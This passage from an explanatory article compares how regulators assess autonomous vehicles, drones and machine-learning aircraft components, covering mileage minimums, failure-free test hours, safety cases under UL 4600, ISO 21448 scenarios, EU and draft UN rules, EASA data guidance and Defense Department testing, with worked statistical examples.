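A drone that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing such a test. To have a 50% chance, it must be more than four times as reliable as the target requires.

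The FAA's criteria also require the test hours to cover factors such as distance, weight, temperature, wind and the number of drones per pilot, including the most adverse combinations. The mix of routes must represent the intended operation. Once a drone has begun the tests, the report must include all its flights, so the manufacturer cannot leave out flights that went badly. The manufacturer could still practise beforehand with other drones of the same design.

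In 2022, Matternet's M2 delivery drone became the first drone to receive a type certificate by this route. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a different system for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the FAA instead of applying for a type certificate. That would make approval quicker, but the relevance of the flight testing would depend on the standards the FAA accepts.

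### Standards based on argument

The DMV acknowledged that no single safety standard covers all of automated driving, so it lets developers choose their standards and explain how they applied them. One standard they could choose is UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no minimum mileage and no pass mark for driving performance.

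UL 4600 lists the subjects that the safety case must address, such as the operational design domain, machine learning, maintenance, and interaction with people, along with common mistakes. The developer can depart from some items if it gives a reason. An assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. A developer that used 10 million dry-weather miles to support a claim about rain would have to explain why those miles are relevant, which a simple mileage rule might not require.

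The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether claims in the safety case remain true in service. For the claim that a car stops for school buses, the developer could count wrong responses per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses. If the limit were one and the fleet had five, the claim would be false even if nobody had been hurt. This indicator could have revealed Waymo's school-bus problem if someone had thought to include it and the cars had recorded their own mistakes.

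The main weakness of UL 4600 is that its result depends on the quality of the argument and the assessor. Two developers can conform to it with very different amounts of experience. An assessor who knows less about the system than its developer may miss a weak assumption in a long, well-written case.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the dangers a vehicle can pose even when nothing is broken. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera, or software may misinterpret a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

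| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer confirms that the vehicle behaves safely | The developer improves the vehicle or restricts its use, then tests it again |
| Unknown | No action needed unless the scenario turns out to be hazardous | The developer searches for such scenarios and argues that few remain |

The developer must show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. It can test the vehicle directly in known scenarios. For unknown ones, it can combine methods such as random simulation, long road tests and analysis of earlier accidents. It must continue to monitor the vehicle after release because new scenarios will appear.

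California's rules use similar language, suggesting that a safety case describe how testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". A developer cannot list the scenarios it does not know about, so it has to explain how its testing covers them. The estimates of unseen kinds described earlier could support that explanation, within their limits.

Under ISO 21448, the developer also sets a *validation target*, such as a number of test hours, based on the level of risk it considers acceptable. Suppose the limit is one injury per 10 million hours, and one hazardous manoeuvre in 100 causes an injury. The vehicle can then make at most one hazardous manoeuvre per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a hazardous manoeuvre, whereas a test that counted only injuries would take 30 million hours without an injury.

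The test can be shorter only because of the assumption that one manoeuvre in 100 causes an injury. If the true figure is one in ten, the test should have lasted 3 million hours. A developer therefore needs separate evidence for this ratio, and it should come from the intended place of use, because a swerve on a busy street is more likely to injure someone than one on an empty road.

### European and UN rules

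The European Union has made several of these ideas legally binding. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements that fully automated vehicles must meet for *type approval*, which a manufacturer needs before it can sell them. It has applied since 2022 and covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and automated valet parking. As adopted, it was limited to small production runs, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of each type a year.

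The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can handle ordinary traffic, critical situations and its own failures throughout its ODD. The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turning and crossing at junctions, obstacles, and vehicles that cut in. The manufacturer must add others relevant to the vehicle's use. The minimum set guarantees basic coverage, but the additional scenarios depend on the manufacturer's analysis.

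The approval authority assesses the safety concept and audits the *safety management system*, the organisation's procedures for finding and controlling risks. The vehicle also undergoes physical tests on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer can use simulation as evidence, but must show that the simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with those of physical tests. Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer must monitor it and report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities.

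A track test can check how the vehicle responds to a cut-in at a particular distance and speed, but it cannot show how often the vehicle will meet such cut-ins or fail in service. The regulation therefore also requires the manufacturer to set an overall limit on risk. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation but allows other measures that the manufacturer can justify.

To demonstrate this limit using only driving data, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each operating ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years. At an average of 25 mph, it would cover 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's total up to June 2026. In practice, the manufacturer has to support the claim with scenario tests, simulation and analysis before the vehicle enters service, then check it by monitoring the vehicle in service.

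The United Nations has been developing similar rules for countries beyond the EU. In January 2026 its working group on automated vehicles approved two drafts and sent them to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote planned for June. One is for countries that use type approval, and the other is for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. New UN vehicle regulations allow six months for objections, so one adopted in June could not take effect before 2027.

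The drafts call for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. They set no universal mileage requirement. If countries accept one another's approvals, a developer could avoid repeating the same tests in each one, but would still need evidence that the vehicle can cope with local differences, such as driving on the left or unfamiliar road signs.

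### Data requirements for learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities have concentrated on the data used to train and test a learned component. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the component's ODD and show that their data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD in sufficient detail, and representative if their distribution is similar to the one the component will encounter in use.

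The requirements that data be complete and representative can conflict. Suppose a camera system must detect runways, and one landing in 10,000 is in thick fog. A representative set of 5,000 images has a 61% chance of containing no thick fog, so it may be incomplete. If the developer adds 1,000 foggy images, the set may become complete, but fog will be greatly overrepresented. The developer would then have to reweight the test results to estimate the system's failure rate in use.

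EASA also asks for evidence that the component will perform on new data. This matters because complete data do not guarantee correct answers, as the experiments on rotated digits showed. EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but does not yet cover more advanced automation. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, a step towards formal rules.

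The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a set of approval requirements. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA can assess a fixed version before approving it, and the service record that follows applies to that version. A component that changes during each flight would need continual assurance. The roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses and extending to more critical ones as experience accumulates.

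This gradual approach has the same limitation as the drone licences described earlier. Thousands of hours in which a pilot checks a component's route recommendations do not show what would happen without the pilot.

### The US Defense Department's guidance

Military systems pose a further difficulty because an enemy will try to create conditions that testers have not covered. The US Defense Department's September 2025 guidebook advises test programmes on test adequacy, task-based certification and performance growth curves, but does not set a universal number of hours or miles.

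Testing is *adequate* when it provides enough evidence for the decision at hand. A commander needs less evidence to use a robot to carry supplies along a fenced road than to have it drive through a crowded town.

*Task-based certification* approves a system for particular tasks, much like the licences that Tate and colleagues proposed. Testers also need to examine combinations of tasks. If a robot succeeds at each of four tasks 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it will complete all four in sequence about 92% of the time. The true figure could be lower if, for example, an error in mapping a building also makes the robot's later search fail.

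A *performance growth curve* plots results across successive versions or periods of testing. It can show whether development is on course and how much more testing to plan. But the tests must remain equally difficult, and each version needs enough of them. If one version succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and the next in 47, the improvement from 90% to 94% could easily be due to chance. The final version still needs its own tests even if the upward trend is clear, because the trend describes the development programme as a whole.

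### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Ease of checking | Room for gaming | Cost to a small developer | Relevance to actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's mileage minimum | High for the total, low for the mix of conditions | Choosing easy miles or classifying failures favourably | Moderate for cars, high for trucks | Depends on how the miles are distributed |
| Failure-free drone hours | High, if the FAA agrees the tests in advance | Practising with drones whose flights do not count | Rises with the number of people below | High for the approved design and operation |
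| Prescribed scenarios and track tests | High | Tuning the system to expected tests | Moderate | High for those scenarios, unknown for others |
| Safety case | Low without expert assessors | Omitting awkward evidence or choosing a lenient assessor | High in engineering time | Potentially high, if the argument matches the use |
| Complete and representative data | Moderate | Choosing categories that hide gaps | High if data are expensive | High for the inputs, indirect for performance |

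Mileage totals are the easiest evidence to check because an auditor can compare them with vehicle records, but they are also easy to inflate with uneventful driving. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring, for instance, 2,000 miles on wet nights and 500 encounters with cyclists, and by inspecting a random sample of the log. It would not need to know anything about the software to do this. The data would cost more to collect, and developers would still concentrate on whatever the regulator counted.

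Prescribed scenarios are harder to game if the authority chooses the exact speeds and distances on the day of the test. A developer that knows the test is a cut-in at 60 km/h with a gap of 10 metres could tune the software for that case. If the speed can be anywhere from 30 to 120 km/h and the gap from 5 to 50 metres, the developer has to make the software work across both ranges.

The cost of producing evidence is harder for small developers to bear. At an assumed $3 a mile, including the safety driver, 500,000 truck miles cost $1.5 million per phase. This is a small expense for a large company but could use up much of a start-up's funding. A safety case may require fewer miles, but it needs specialist staff and an independent assessment, which cost almost as much for a small fleet as for a large one. Counting comparable miles from other states, as California does for trucks, reduces the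 burden, provided officials check carefully that the miles are comparable.

Monitoring in service provides the most relevant evidence because it records the system in actual use, but this evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk. A regulator can limit that risk by keeping the first fleet small, but the early data will then be too sparse to reveal rare failures. Suppose a robotaxi averages one serious failure per million miles. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a fleet of 20 would take 500 days on average to have one such failure, while a fleet of 2,000 would take five days.
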